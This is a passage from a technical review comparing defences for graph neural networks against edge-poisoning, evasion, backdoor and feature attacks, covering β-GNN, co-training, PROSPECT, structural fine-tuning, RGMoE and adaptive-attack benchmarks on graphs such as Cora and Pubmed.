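Part of the running time of Pro-GNN and GCN-SVD grows with *N*³, so doubling the number of nodes makes that part take eight times as long. Pro-GNN repeats this computation throughout training. According to *GARNET*, ten runs of the original version of Pro-GNN on Pubmed would have taken an estimated 30 days. Pro-GNN and RGCN also use memory that grows with *N*². On Pubmed, one matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes takes about 1.6 GB at standard precision, and training needs several such matrices.

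The formulas make some of the rivals look slower than they are. All of these methods pass information along the edges in much the same way, but Aslan and colleagues give the time for this step as *KMH* for β-GNN and *KMN* for the others. Since *N* is 19,717 on Pubmed and a GCN often has fewer than 100 hidden units, this exaggerates the difference by a factor of at least 200. They also state that GCN-Jaccard's filter takes time proportional to *M*², but the filter makes only one comparison per edge, so its time should be proportional to *M*.

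Aslan and colleagues don't report how long β-GNN took to train, and the largest graph they tested was Pubmed. It is reasonable to expect β-GNN to need little computation on larger graphs, but they didn't measure this. GARNET's running time also grows almost in proportion to the size of the graph, and its developers ran it on a graph of 2.4 million nodes in about four hours.

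## How else can a GNN and an MLP be combined?

β-GNN trains a GNN and an MLP side by side and averages their outputs with a single weight. In other designs, the two models label nodes for each other, copy each other's predictions, or share one set of parameters that trains first without the edges and then with them. Two of these designs kept more of their accuracy on Cora under Metattack than β-GNN did. Another produces an MLP that needs no edges once training ends, so later changes to the graph can't affect it.

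### Why a second GNN doesn't help

An MLP is useful to combine with a GNN because it doesn't take the graph's edges as input. *Towards Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Calibrated Co-Training* (Wu, Wu et al., 2022) tested an ensemble of two GNNs, a GCN and a GAT. This ensemble did poorly against Metattack on Cora because the changed edges harmed both models.

Both models combine information from the same neighbours, so a false edge tends to mislead both. A weighted average cannot correct an error they share. In the β-GNN experiments, Metattack lowered the accuracy of both models on Cora to about 60%.

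### Co-training

Co-training is an older method for learning from few labels, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998. It needs two models that see different information about the same items. Wu and colleagues applied it to graphs under the name C2oG, with a structure model, such as a GCN, and a feature model, such as an MLP. The procedure is:

1. Train each model on the labelled nodes.
2. Let each model predict the classes of the unlabelled nodes, and select its most confident predictions for each class.
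3. Add these predictions to the training set as if they were true labels. If both models select the same node, keep the label from the more confident one.
4. Train both models again on the larger set, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds or until no unlabelled nodes remain.

The final prediction is the equal average of the two outputs.

Each model adds 250 labels per round, but Cora has only about 250 true training labels, so after one round up to two thirds of the labels are predictions. Training on these predictions lets each model learn from the other, but it also spreads mistakes. If a poisoned GCN assigns a paper the wrong topic with high confidence, the MLP trains on that wrong label.

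The first of C2oG's two safeguards is calibration. Suppose the GCN gives a topic a probability of 0.7 and is right 90% of the time at that level, while the MLP gives a different topic 0.8 and is right 75% of the time. Without calibration, C2oG would choose the MLP's label, although the GCN's is more reliable. C2oG divides each model's scores by a temperature fitted on the validation nodes. This can put the two models on the same scale, though it does little to separate either model's correct predictions from its errors. Wu and colleagues found that an uncalibrated GCN was underconfident, as in the example above. They don't report the ensemble's accuracy without calibration, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

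The second safeguard keeps the classes in proportion. If 30% of the labelled papers belong to one topic, 30% of each model's new labels must also be for that topic. Without this rule, the ensemble assigned more and more of Cora's papers to one dominant class as the rounds went on, and its accuracy fell.

The table shows accuracy on Cora after Metattack changed 20% of the edges, for several structure models alone and co-trained with an MLP. APPNP and GCNII are GNNs designed to carry more of a node's own features through the layers. The last two models don't use the words in the abstracts. One is a GCN that gives each paper a single, unique feature, and the other is an MLP whose input describes each paper's position in the graph.

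| Structure model | Alone, clean | Alone, attacked | Co-trained, clean | Co-trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.5% | 59.6% | 84.1% | 76.7% |
| APPNP | 86.0% | 61.4% | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| GCNII | 85.6% | 58.8% | 85.3% | 68.5% |
| GCN without words | 69.7% | 45.7% | 83.1% | 78.9% |
| MLP on graph positions | 78.3% | 54.6% | 83.6% | 80.8% |

Co-training lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points and raised accuracy under attack by 9 to 33 points. The two models without words were the least accurate alone but the most accurate after co-training on the attacked graph. This fits the idea that partners should share as little input as possible. But with 20% of edges changed on Citeseer and Pubmed, the ordinary GCN was a better partner for the MLP than the GCN without words.

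Co-training also compares well with β-GNN. On Cora, under the same attack budget, β-GNN with a GCN backbone reached 68.6% accuracy, 9.8 points above the undefended GCN, while co-training gained 17.1 points from almost the same starting accuracy. The exchange of labels probably explains part of the difference, because Wu and colleagues also tried averaging the two models without co-training, and accuracy rose quickly over the first few rounds of co-training. On Pubmed, where an MLP alone is already accurate, co-training reached 87.0% and β-GNN 86.3%.

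Wu and colleagues attacked larger graphs with PR-BCD. On Cora-Full, which has 19,793 papers in 70 classes, changing 20% of the edges lowered a GCN's accuracy from 64.5% to 55.1% and the co-trained ensemble's from 66.4% to 63.6%. On a graph of computer products sold by Amazon, co-training lowered clean accuracy by about one point, and the result under the strongest attack varied by almost six points between runs.

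Co-training still gives the GCN half the weight in the final average. At that weight, the margin bound cannot protect any node, so co-training offers no guarantee against edges that an attacker changes after training.

### Mutual distillation

Distillation trains one model to match another model's probabilities. UM-GNN, an older defence, uses distillation in one direction only, training a feature model to match the GNN. Wu and colleagues found that UM-GNN did slightly better than co-training when the attack was small, but much worse as the attack grew. They attribute this to the GNN passing its errors on to the feature model.

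PROSPECT, by Deng and colleagues, uses distillation in both directions. It trains a GraphSAGE and an MLP at the same time, each with its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}} = \frac{1}{|V_L|}\sum_{i\in V_L}\text{CE}\big(y_i,\hat{y}_{\text{GNN},i}\big) + \frac{\alpha_1 t_1^2}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\text{KL}\big(\hat{y}^{(t_1)}_{\text{MLP},i}\,\big\|\,\hat{y}^{(t_1)}_{\text{GNN},i}\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLP}} = \frac{1}{|V_L|}\sum_{i\in V_L}\text{CE}\big(y_i,\hat{y}_{\text{MLP},i}\big) + \frac{\alpha_2 t_2^2}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\text{KL}\big(\hat{y}^{(t_2)}_{\text{GNN},i}\,\big\|\,\hat{y}^{(t_2)}_{\text{MLP},i}\big).$$

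The first term in each loss is the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes *V*_L. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. It covers all nodes *V* whose features are available during training, including unlabelled ones. α₁ and α₂ set the strength of distillation, and the temperatures *t*₁ and *t*₂ make the probabilities less extreme before the comparison.

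Suppose the GNN gives an unlabelled node's true class 0.4 and the MLP gives it 0.8. The GNN's loss pulls 0.4 upwards, and the MLP's loss pulls 0.8 downwards. If both models learn at the same speed, the MLP picks up part of the GNN's error while correcting it. PROSPECT therefore alternates their learning rates. In a period of *T*₀ epochs (passes through the training data), the MLP's rate at epoch *T* is

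$$\eta = \begin{cases}\eta_{\min}+\tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{2\pi T}{T_0}\right) & T < T_0/2,\\[2pt] \eta_{\min} & T \ge T_0/2.\end{cases}$$

The GNN's learning rate follows the same schedule as the MLP's, half a period later. With a period of 100 epochs, the MLP's rate falls from its maximum to its minimum over the first 50 epochs while the GNN hardly changes, and then they swap roles. The MLP trains first, when the GNN has learned little from the poisoned graph. In tests on six attacked graphs, this schedule beat a fixed rate, alternating the rates alone, and lowering the rates alone.

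The table shows accuracy after Metattack had changed 15% of the edges. GLNN is one-way distillation, in which a finished GraphSAGE teaches an MLP.

| Model | Citeseer | PolBlogs | UAI | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP alone | 66.0% | 52.2% | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| GraphSAGE alone | 70.4% | 77.3% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| GLNN's MLP | 71.9% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 66.5% |
| PROSPECT's GraphSAGE | 74.8% | 92.3% | 69.5% | 71.0% |
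| PROSPECT's MLP | 74.8% | 94.0% | 69.1% | 73.2% |

On all four graphs, both PROSPECT models were more accurate than either model trained alone, but their lead over other defences was sometimes tiny, as on Citeseer, where GPRGNN with GARNET reached 74.5%. GraphSAGE's accuracy on attacked UAI is much higher here than the 41.2% Deng and colleagues report in their count of which nodes each model classifies correctly. The settings evidently differed, and the potential gain from adding an MLP on UAI may be smaller than those counts suggest.

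PROSPECT's MLP was more accurate than an ordinary GraphSAGE on all eight clean graphs, with 84.5% against 83.6% on Cora and 69.0% against 60.6% on UAI. On Chameleon, its accuracy of 53.4% was higher than GraphSAGE's but 3.3 points below a GCN's.

### Predicting without the edges

After training, PROSPECT's user can discard the GNN and keep the MLP, which doesn't use the edges. An evasion attack on the edges therefore can't change the MLP's predictions, however many edges the attacker changes and whatever they know about the model. This is why Deng and colleagues didn't run evasion attacks on it.

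β-GNN, by contrast, guarantees this only for nodes on which its MLP is confident enough to outweigh the GNN. PROSPECT's MLP is also fast, since it doesn't have to collect information from neighbours. On attacked Cora, it made predictions about 500 times faster than GCN-SVD.

The protection doesn't extend to poisoning, because the GNN's errors can reach the MLP through distillation. The MLP also can't respond to genuine changes in the graph. If an item's features stay the same but its new links show that its class has changed, the MLP's prediction doesn't change.

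### What the MLP learns on PolBlogs

On PolBlogs, an MLP trained alone scored 52.2%, about the same as guessing, while the distilled MLP scored 94.0% with the same features.

This is probably because each blog's only feature is one that no other blog has, which is also why GCN-Jaccard collapses on this graph. The MLP's first layer therefore has a separate set of weights for each blog. Training on labels alone adjusts only the weights that belong to labelled blogs, so the MLP's predictions for the other blogs are guesses. The distillation term covers every blog, so the MLP can store the GNN's prediction for each one, as in a lookup table.

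GLNN's result supports this explanation. Its MLP scored 77.5% after learning from a GraphSAGE that scored 77.3%, which is what copying would produce.

Memorising doesn't explain why PROSPECT did so much better than GLNN. Deng and colleagues attribute PROSPECT's robustness to clean knowledge the MLP gets from the features, but the PolBlogs features seem to contain none. Perhaps the MLP preserves the GNN's earlier predictions, and matching them gives the GNN a steadier target than the few true labels in a poisoned graph. One could test this by replacing the MLP with a table of the GNN's past predictions.

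A lookup table is useless for a blog that wasn't in the graph during training. Deng and colleagues hid 20% of the test nodes until after training, but they report a single accuracy for all test nodes. An MLP that classified 94% of the visible blogs and 52% of the hidden ones correctly would still score about 86%. A separate accuracy for the hidden blogs would show whether the MLP had learned anything it could apply to new ones.

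Memorising may also contribute to the results on graphs with real features. During training, the MLP receives the GNN's predictions for the same papers it is later tested on. Citeseer has 3,703 features for 2,110 papers, so an MLP could probably fit almost any set of answers for them.

### Features first, edges later

A GCN becomes an MLP when the identity matrix replaces its normalised adjacency matrix. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, Ai, Zhu and colleagues use this to combine the two in sequence instead of side by side. Their first method, structural fine-tuning, trains a GNN with the identity matrix for the usual number of epochs, then with the real graph for only three to five more.

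The fine-tuning stage also has a contrastive loss. The method copies the graph and replaces each training node's features with the average of features from nodes of other classes. These features are misleading, so any useful information in the copy has to come from the edges. The loss brings the GNN's vectors for the real graph closer to those for the copy, which is meant to make the GNN learn more from the structure.

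Their second method, progressive structural training, adds the edges gradually. It usually has four stages, which use random samples of 25%, 50% and 75% of the edges, and then all of them. Each stage starts from the parameters learned in the previous one.

Ai and colleagues also tested β-GNN, alone and with their methods. In the table, "attacked" means that Metattack had changed 20% of the edges.

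| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | Pubmed, clean | Pubmed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.9% | 64.2% | 71.7% | 59.6% | 86.9% | 80.1% |
| GCN, fine-tuning | 83.4% | 79.4% | 75.1% | 73.7% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| GCN, progressive | 82.5% | 81.1% | 73.4% | 69.8% | 86.2% | 84.8% |
| β-GNN | 81.4% | 76.1% | 71.2% | 62.4% | 86.8% | 76.5% |
| β-GNN, fine-tuning | 81.8% | 77.9% | 74.7% | 72.1% | 87.1% | 80.8% |

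Both methods made the GCN much more robust and added little or no training time, although fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy on Pubmed by 1.5 points. They also improved β-GNN, which suggests that averaging with an MLP doesn't remove all the damage that poisoning does to the GNN.

These tests are a partial check of β-GNN by another group, not a replication of the original experiments. On Cora, the accuracy is similar to the 74.8% Aslan and colleagues reported with GPRGNN, but on Pubmed it is about 10 points lower than theirs. The Pubmed accuracy is also lower than the undefended GCN's and well below the 84% an MLP alone reached in the original experiments. Either the ensemble gave the MLP too little weight or the MLP trained badly. The settings may be the cause, since RGCN, GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard also did worse than the undefended GCN on this graph.

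Ai and colleagues explain their methods with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The information that the features *X* and edges *A* give about the labels *Y* splits into two parts:

$$I\big((X,A);Y\big) = I(X;Y) + I(A;Y\mid X).$$

An attacker who changes only edges can reduce only the second part. Ai and colleagues argue that the changed edges do the most harm when combined with the original features, so they should do less harm to a model that receives different features. When they added a little random noise to Cora's features, a GCN's accuracy under attack rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

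One explanation for this result is that Metattack works mainly by making the model learn bad parameters, as Zügner and Günnemann found. Structural fine-tuning learns most of its parameters without any edges, so it avoids much of this harm. Ai and colleagues also found that more than five epochs of fine-tuning let the attack poison the model. Extra information in the noisy features can't explain the result, since adding random noise never increases what the data reveal about the labels.

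If this explanation is right, the methods should help less against attacks that give a node misleading neighbours at prediction time, because the finished model sums over neighbours like any other GCN. The main experiments don't test this directly with a targeted attack such as Nettack, but they do include PR-BCD on a citation graph with 169,000 papers. Changing 10% of the edges lowered a GCN's accuracy from 66.9% to 29.5%. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 41.5%, which is still a large loss.

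### A different weight for each node

β-GNN's single weight can't suit both attacked and unattacked nodes. A mixture of experts avoids this limit. It consists of several models, called experts, and a router that decides for each input which experts to use and how much weight to give them.

In *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, Feng, Ma and Dai (2025) built such a mixture, RGMoE, to defend against several kinds of attack. It has up to 48 experts and uses the best-scoring sixth of them for each node. The experts and the router are all GCNs, so the design has no MLP. It is still relevant to β-GNN because it shows what can go wrong when the weights depend on the graph.

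An ordinary mixture of this kind was not robust. In a backdoor attack, the attacker attaches small groups of new nodes, called triggers, to some training nodes and gives those training nodes a false label. The model learns to predict that label for any node with a trigger. About 20% of the experts mostly resisted one such attack, but the router sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to robust experts.

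During training, RGMoE estimates how much each neighbour contributes to each expert's output and penalises experts that rely on the same neighbours. It also measures how strongly the experts disagree about each node, and treats a node as suspicious if its disagreement is more than one standard deviation above the mean. For suspicious nodes, it trains the router towards the average prediction of all experts, which gives more influence to experts that disagree with the rest.

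RGMoE worked very well against backdoors. One attack on Cora succeeded 89.6% of the time against a GCN and 0.3% of the time against RGMoE. When Feng and colleagues replaced the trained router with a random choice of experts, the success rate rose to 61.2%.

The results were weaker for changed edges. When PR-BCD changed 5% of Cora's edges, RGMoE reached 70.1%, compared with 65.5% for a GCN and about 74% for both GNNGuard and the soft median. With 10% changed, it reached 64.9%, similar to what MLPs have scored on Cora in other studies without edges. The experts may rely on different neighbours, but an attacker who adds enough false neighbours can still mislead most of them. On two larger graphs, however, RGMoE beat all the other defences in the comparison.

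An attacker who changes edges can also manipulate a router that reads the graph. Suppose the router sets the GNN's weight β separately for each node, and the MLP gives a node's true class a probability of 0.8 in a two-class task. At β = 0.3, the ensemble gives the true class at least 0.56 whatever the GNN predicts. If the changed edges also make the router raise β to 0.5, a GNN that gives the true class a probability of 0 lowers this to 0.40, and the prediction changes. The margin bound protects a node only if the attacker can't change its β, or if the design sets an upper limit on β.

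Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of an attack. An attack that causes the same errors in all the experts produces no disagreement. Even on a clean graph, the threshold would flag about 16% of nodes if the disagreement scores followed a normal distribution.

A router can avoid the first problem by ignoring the edges. Mowst, a mixture published in 2024, chooses between an MLP and a GNN based on the MLP's confidence, so changing edges after training can't alter the choice. Changed edges can still cause the GNN to make wrong predictions for nodes on which the MLP isn't confident, and such a router can't detect whether a node's edges have become unreliable.

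### The designs side by side

The table gives each design's clean accuracy on Cora, with the undefended GNN's accuracy from the same study in brackets. The studies split the data differently, so comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows. Feng and colleagues don't report RGMoE's accuracy on an unattacked graph, so its figure is for unattacked nodes in a graph with a backdoor.

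| Design | What it combines | When it needs the graph | Clean accuracy on Cora | Strongest edge attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-GNN | Outputs of a GCN and an MLP, with one learned weight | Training and prediction | 83.2% (83.6%) | Metattack, 20% of edges |
| Co-training | A GCN and an MLP that label nodes for each other | Training and prediction | 84.1% (83.5%) | Metattack and PR-BCD, 20% |
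| PROSPECT's MLP | An MLP and a GraphSAGE that copy each other's predictions | Training only | 84.5% (83.6%) | Metattack, 20% |
| Structural fine-tuning | One set of parameters, trained without and then with edges | Last training epochs and prediction | 83.4% (82.9%) | Metattack and GraD (a later poisoning attack), 20% |
| RGMoE | Up to 48 GCNs, with weights for each node | Training and prediction | 89.8% (89.9%) | PR-BCD, 10% |

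## Does the ensemble withstand an attacker who knows it?

The ensemble probably withstands such an attacker less well than the published results suggest. Aslan and colleagues attacked β-GNN with edges chosen to fool a simplified GCN, without taking the MLP or β into account. An attacker who knows about both can choose edges that do more damage, poison the graph without lowering β, or change features, which also affect the MLP. Other defences lost much of their apparent robustness when researchers designed attacks against them. Unlike most of those defences, the ensemble can guarantee some predictions whatever happens to the edges, as long as β is below 0.5 and the MLP is confident enough.

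### Seven defences under adaptive attack

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, by Mujkanovic and colleagues, surveys 49 defences from major conferences and journals. Almost all the developers had tested their defences with transfer attacks, usually Nettack or Metattack. Such a test shows only whether a defence withstands edge changes designed to fool a different model.

Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted the defences into categories and picked seven, usually the most cited in each category. They then designed attacks against each one, with full knowledge of the model, its parameters and the data. They tested targeted and untargeted attacks, each as both evasion and poisoning. They used Citeseer and a version of Cora with the same numbers of papers, edges and features as the one in the β-GNN experiments. They also tuned the defences to be more robust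 against the new attacks, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the results.

| Defence | How it works | How the adaptive attack got around it |
|---|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | Used only edges that the filter keeps |
| GCN-SVD | Keeps the strongest patterns in the graph | Connected high-degree nodes, which shape those patterns |
| Pro-GNN | Learns a new graph during training | Attacked several copies trained from different random starts |
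| RGCN | Gives less weight to nodes with high variance | Followed the gradient of the model itself |
| GNNGuard | Gives similar neighbours more weight | Connected nodes with very similar features and deleted more edges |
| GRAND | Averages randomly altered features over neighbours, then applies an MLP | Kept the random alterations fixed and started from an attack on Pro-GNN |
| Soft median | Gives outlying neighbours less weight | Treated every node as a possible neighbour when computing the gradient |

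Some of these attacks were easy to design. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first working attack on GCN-Jaccard. The attack's edges joined papers from different classes as often as those of an attack on an undefended GCN. Papers on different topics often share some words, so the attacker had plenty of edges to choose from.

The attack on GCN-SVD took about three days, because the gradient through the model's filter is unstable. The attack avoids that gradient by estimating how much of each new edge would survive the filter. It scores every node between 0 and 1 for how well the strongest patterns represent it, then averages the scores of the edge's two nodes. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.7, about 80% of the edge's weight survives. If they are 0.15 and 0.05, only about 10% survives, so adding the edge uses up one of the attacker's allowed changes with little effect.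 With at most 5% of edges changed, untargeted attacks lowered the accuracy of GCN-SVD to 24% in one setting and 9% in another, compared with about 60% for an MLP on Cora.

To summarise the untargeted results, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the attacker's budget. They measured the area between this curve and an MLP's accuracy, up to the budget where the two meet. Beyond that budget, a user would do better to ignore the graph. For targeted attacks, they measured the whole area under the curve.

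Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average compared with transfer attacks, which isn't the same as lowering accuracy by 40 points. Suppose an MLP scores 60%, and a defended model scores 80% on the clean graph and loses accuracy at a steady rate as more edges are changed. If a transfer attack needs to change 10% of the edges to bring the model down to 60%, and an adaptive attack needs to change only 6%, the area is 40% smaller under the adaptive attack.

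Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN under the strongest untargeted attacks, and most of the others did about equally well. GRAND and the soft median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their developers reported. Models that were more accurate on clean graphs also tended to be more robust, so defences that lost accuracy on clean graphs generally did not gain robustness.

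None of the seven defences combines the outputs of a GNN and an MLP. The survey lists one related method, UM-GNN, but Mujkanovic and colleagues did not attack any defence in its category. The 40% figure is therefore a reason to doubt results from transfer attacks, but it can't be used to estimate how much β-GNN would lose.

### A benchmark of transfer attacks

Ngo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with seven attacks, nine defences and six graphs. It took 453,461 training runs, 78% of which were for choosing the models' settings. For each model, they attacked 50 nodes that it had classified correctly: ten with the highest degrees, ten with the lowest, ten with the largest margins, ten with the smallest and ten chosen at random. They repeated this on five data splits with three runs each.

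Nettack evasion attacks that changed one edge per target on Cora caused errors on 6.8% of the targets for GNNGuard and 29.6% for a GCN. The table shows averages over all seven attacks for the GCN and six of the defences, again with one changed edge.

| Model | Cora, evasion | Cora, poisoning | Pubmed, evasion | Chameleon, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 26.7% | 29.4% | 30.6% | 36.9% |
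| RGCN | 26.8% | 30.2% | 31.4% | 25.0% |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5% | 25.7% | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 20.8% | 24.0% | 28.5% | not reported |
| GARNET | 18.9% | 20.5% | 16.0% | 13.7% |
| GRAND | 16.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 2.3% |
| GNNGuard | 7.4% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

GNNGuard's perfect score on Chameleon is misleading because, as Ngo and colleagues explain, it deleted every edge in the graph and left the attacks no edges to exploit. An MLP would also score 0% in every evasion column, because the benchmark counts only errors on nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. A GNN–MLP ensemble could therefore score better just by giving the GNN less weight, even if its clean accuracy is poor.

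Ngo and colleagues designed one of the seven attacks, L¹D-RND, as a simple baseline. It picks nodes by their degree and features and changes the edges to them, without using a gradient or a substitute model. It took 0.17 seconds to attack 50 papers in Cora with one edge each, compared with about 20 seconds for Nettack.

On homophilous graphs, L¹D-RND was the weakest attack against undefended GNNs. But against one group of defended models, it was the strongest in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests, and against GRAND it was the strongest in 26 of 30. The more elaborate attacks choose edges that harm a substitute model, and a defence may block those edges while leaving other harmful edges that are easy to find. Nettack may therefore fail against a defence because it chose its edges to harm a different model.

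### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ most on GNNGuard. It was the best defence in the benchmark on homophilous graphs, but it wasn't among the defences that kept an advantage under adaptive attack.

Ngo and colleagues wanted a practical test in which neither attacker nor defender knows the other's model or strategy, so they left out attacks designed to defeat a particular defence. GNNGuard stops most attacks on Cora under that assumption, but an attacker who knows that GNNGuard favours similar neighbours can connect nodes with similar features.

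Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on defended models and report that this made little difference. But an adaptive attack that simply follows the defended model's gradient can be as weak as a transfer attack. For example, GNNGuard removes edges whose endpoints have a cosine similarity below 0.1, which can leave the attacker with no gradient for those edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to rearrange this step in their attack, then tested the edge changes it found on the full defence.

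The studies also seem to disagree about high-degree nodes, but both results fit the averaging example because the attack budgets differed. In the benchmark, Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five edges for every target, and attacks caused errors on only 5% to 28% of high-degree nodes, even without a defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues set each target's budget in proportion to its degree, and found that targeted attacks succeeded about equally often at every degree.

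### Evasion when β is fixed

After training, β and the MLP's outputs stay the same however the edges change. Let *g* and *m* be the probabilities from the GNN and the MLP, *y* the true class and *c* a wrong one. The ensemble prefers *c* to *y* when

$$g_c-g_y \;>\; \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,(m_y-m_c).$$

A transfer attack pushes the GNN towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach on the substitute model. An attacker who knows the MLP can instead pick a wrong class that the MLP already gives a fairly high probability. The table gives an example with three classes and β = 0.4.

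| Output | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| GNN after a transfer attack | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Ensemble after a transfer attack | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| GNN after an adaptive attack | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Ensemble after an adaptive attack | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The two attacks do equal damage to the GNN, but only the adaptive attack changes the ensemble's prediction. An untargeted attacker can also calculate which nodes the MLP protects completely and use no edge changes on them. If the MLP protected 40% of the test nodes, a transfer attack that spread its edge changes evenly across the test nodes would waste about 40% of those changes.

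An attacker should find suitable edges more easily than for most of the seven defences, because β-GNN has no filter that blocks the gradient and no random step. RGCN doesn't have a filter either, and Mujkanovic and colleagues needed only its ordinary gradient for a strong attack. One likely difficulty is that a very confident GNN has a gradient close to zero once its scores become probabilities, but the attacker can avoid this by using the scores themselves.

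An attacker with a single target doesn't need gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues used a greedy search that tries every possible change to the edges of the target and its neighbours, keeps the most harmful one and repeats. For a Cora paper with four neighbours, the search tries about 12,400 candidates for each edge it changes. The attacker would have to run the GNN for each candidate, but the MLP only once. This search was usually the strongest targeted attack in their experiments.

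None of this works against PROSPECT's MLP, which an attacker has to poison during training instead.

### Poisoning that keeps β high

Since β depends only on the labelled nodes, an attacker who poisons the graph can try to leave the GNN accurate on those nodes and lower its accuracy on the others.

In the earlier example with 100 labelled nodes, β settles at 0.8 if the GNN misclassifies 20 of them and at 0.1 if it misclassifies 40. Suppose that on an unlabelled node the GNN gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and the MLP gives it 0.6. The ensemble then gives the true class 0.56 and is correct if β = 0.1, but gives it 0.28 and is wrong if β = 0.8. The attacker therefore does better by causing fewer errors on the labelled nodes.

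To find such an attack, they can include β when they compute the gradient through training. The total effect of the graph on the attacker's loss is then

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{dA} = \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta}\frac{d\theta}{dA}+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\psi}\frac{d\psi}{dA}+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\beta}\frac{d\beta}{dA}.$$

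Metattack on a GCN uses only the terms for the edges and the GNN's parameters θ. Meta-PGD could also use the other two terms, which describe how changed edges alter the MLP's parameters ψ and the weight β during joint training.

The attacker might even be able to raise β. On Cora, adding 250 edges between labelled papers on the same topic would give each of the roughly 250 labelled papers two more helpful neighbours on average. With a budget of 10% of Cora's edges, or about 507, the attacker would still have half left for harmful edges elsewhere. The GNN would look more reliable on the labelled papers than it is on the rest, and might learn to rely too much on neighbours.

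It isn't clear how well this would work. Labelled and unlabelled papers share neighbours and model parameters, so misleading the GNN on one group without affecting the other may require changing many edges. In the β-GNN experiments on Pubmed, β changed visibly under Metattack, but Metattack wasn't designed to prevent that. An attack that kept β high would also avoid triggering any alarm based on β.

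A partial remedy is to fit β on nodes that the attacker doesn't know are labelled. Like refitting β after an evasion attack, this would help only against untargeted attacks.

An attacker targeting PROSPECT, which has no β, would try to make the GNN confidently wrong about unlabelled nodes, so that the MLP copies its errors. Computing a gradient through the training of both models would need a lot of memory. Mujkanovic and colleagues had a similar problem with GRAND, which trains on several randomly altered copies of the data, so they used a single copy while searching for the attack.

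### Changed features

The MLP's protection depends on the features staying the same. An attacker who can edit a paper's abstract or a network flow's properties can change the output of both models.

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, worked out the most damaging change to the features of a GCN without nonlinearities. If the squared changes to all features may add up to at most γ, the best attack is

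$$\Delta X^{*}=\sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}\rVert}\;w_1^{\top}.$$

Here **1** is a vector of ones, and *w*₁ is the combination of features that the learned weights amplify most. The attack shifts every node's features in this direction, by an amount proportional to the square root of the node's edge count, including the self-edge. A node with 15 neighbours is therefore shifted twice as far as a node with three.

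The formula holds because a change Δ*X* alters the scores of a GCN with *L* layers by *Â*ᴸΔ*XW*, where *W* is the product of the weight matrices. Multiplying by the normalised adjacency matrix *Â* never makes a vector longer, and it leaves a vector unchanged if its entries are the square roots of the edge counts. A change spread over the nodes in these proportions therefore doesn't shrink when multiplied by *Â*. The largest possible squared change in the scores is λ₁γ, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of *WW*ᵀ.

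The same calculation applies to an MLP without nonlinearities if the identity matrix replaces *Â*. The maximum is again λ₁γ, computed with the MLP's weights. By this measure, averaging over neighbours doesn't reduce the worst-case damage over the whole graph, so an MLP with the same weights would be just as vulnerable as the GCN.

Changing a single node's features usually affects the MLP's prediction for that node more than the GNN's, because the MLP doesn't combine those features with the neighbours'. In the averaging example, a node with four neighbours contributes only a fifth of its own first-layer score. Ngo and colleagues found that feature attacks on undefended GNNs succeeded on 94.85% of low-degree targets but only 11.92% of high-degree ones. This is probably because having more neighbours dilutes the change.

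An ensemble can lose the protection that a node's neighbours give against changed features. Suppose a high-degree node's features change, and the GNN still gives its true class a probability of 0.9, but the MLP's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2. In a two-class task with β = 0.3, the ensemble gives the true class 0.41 and is wrong, while the GNN alone would be right. With β = 0.7, the ensemble gives it 0.69 and is right. A low β protects against changed edges but makes the ensemble more vulnerable to changed features.

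Mafi and colleagues turned their formula into an attack called SepAttack. It did more damage than Nettack and IG-Attack, which uses integrated gradients, in all 20 targeted comparisons on Cora and Citeseer, and it was up to 70 times as fast as Nettack. On graphs with continuous features, changes computed for a GCN did 97% to 104% as much damage to four other GNNs, including GAT and GraphSAGE, so an attacker may not need to know which GNN an ensemble uses. The MLP has its own weights and may be most sensitive to a different combination of features. To damage both models, an attacker might have to choose changes that are less than optimal against each.

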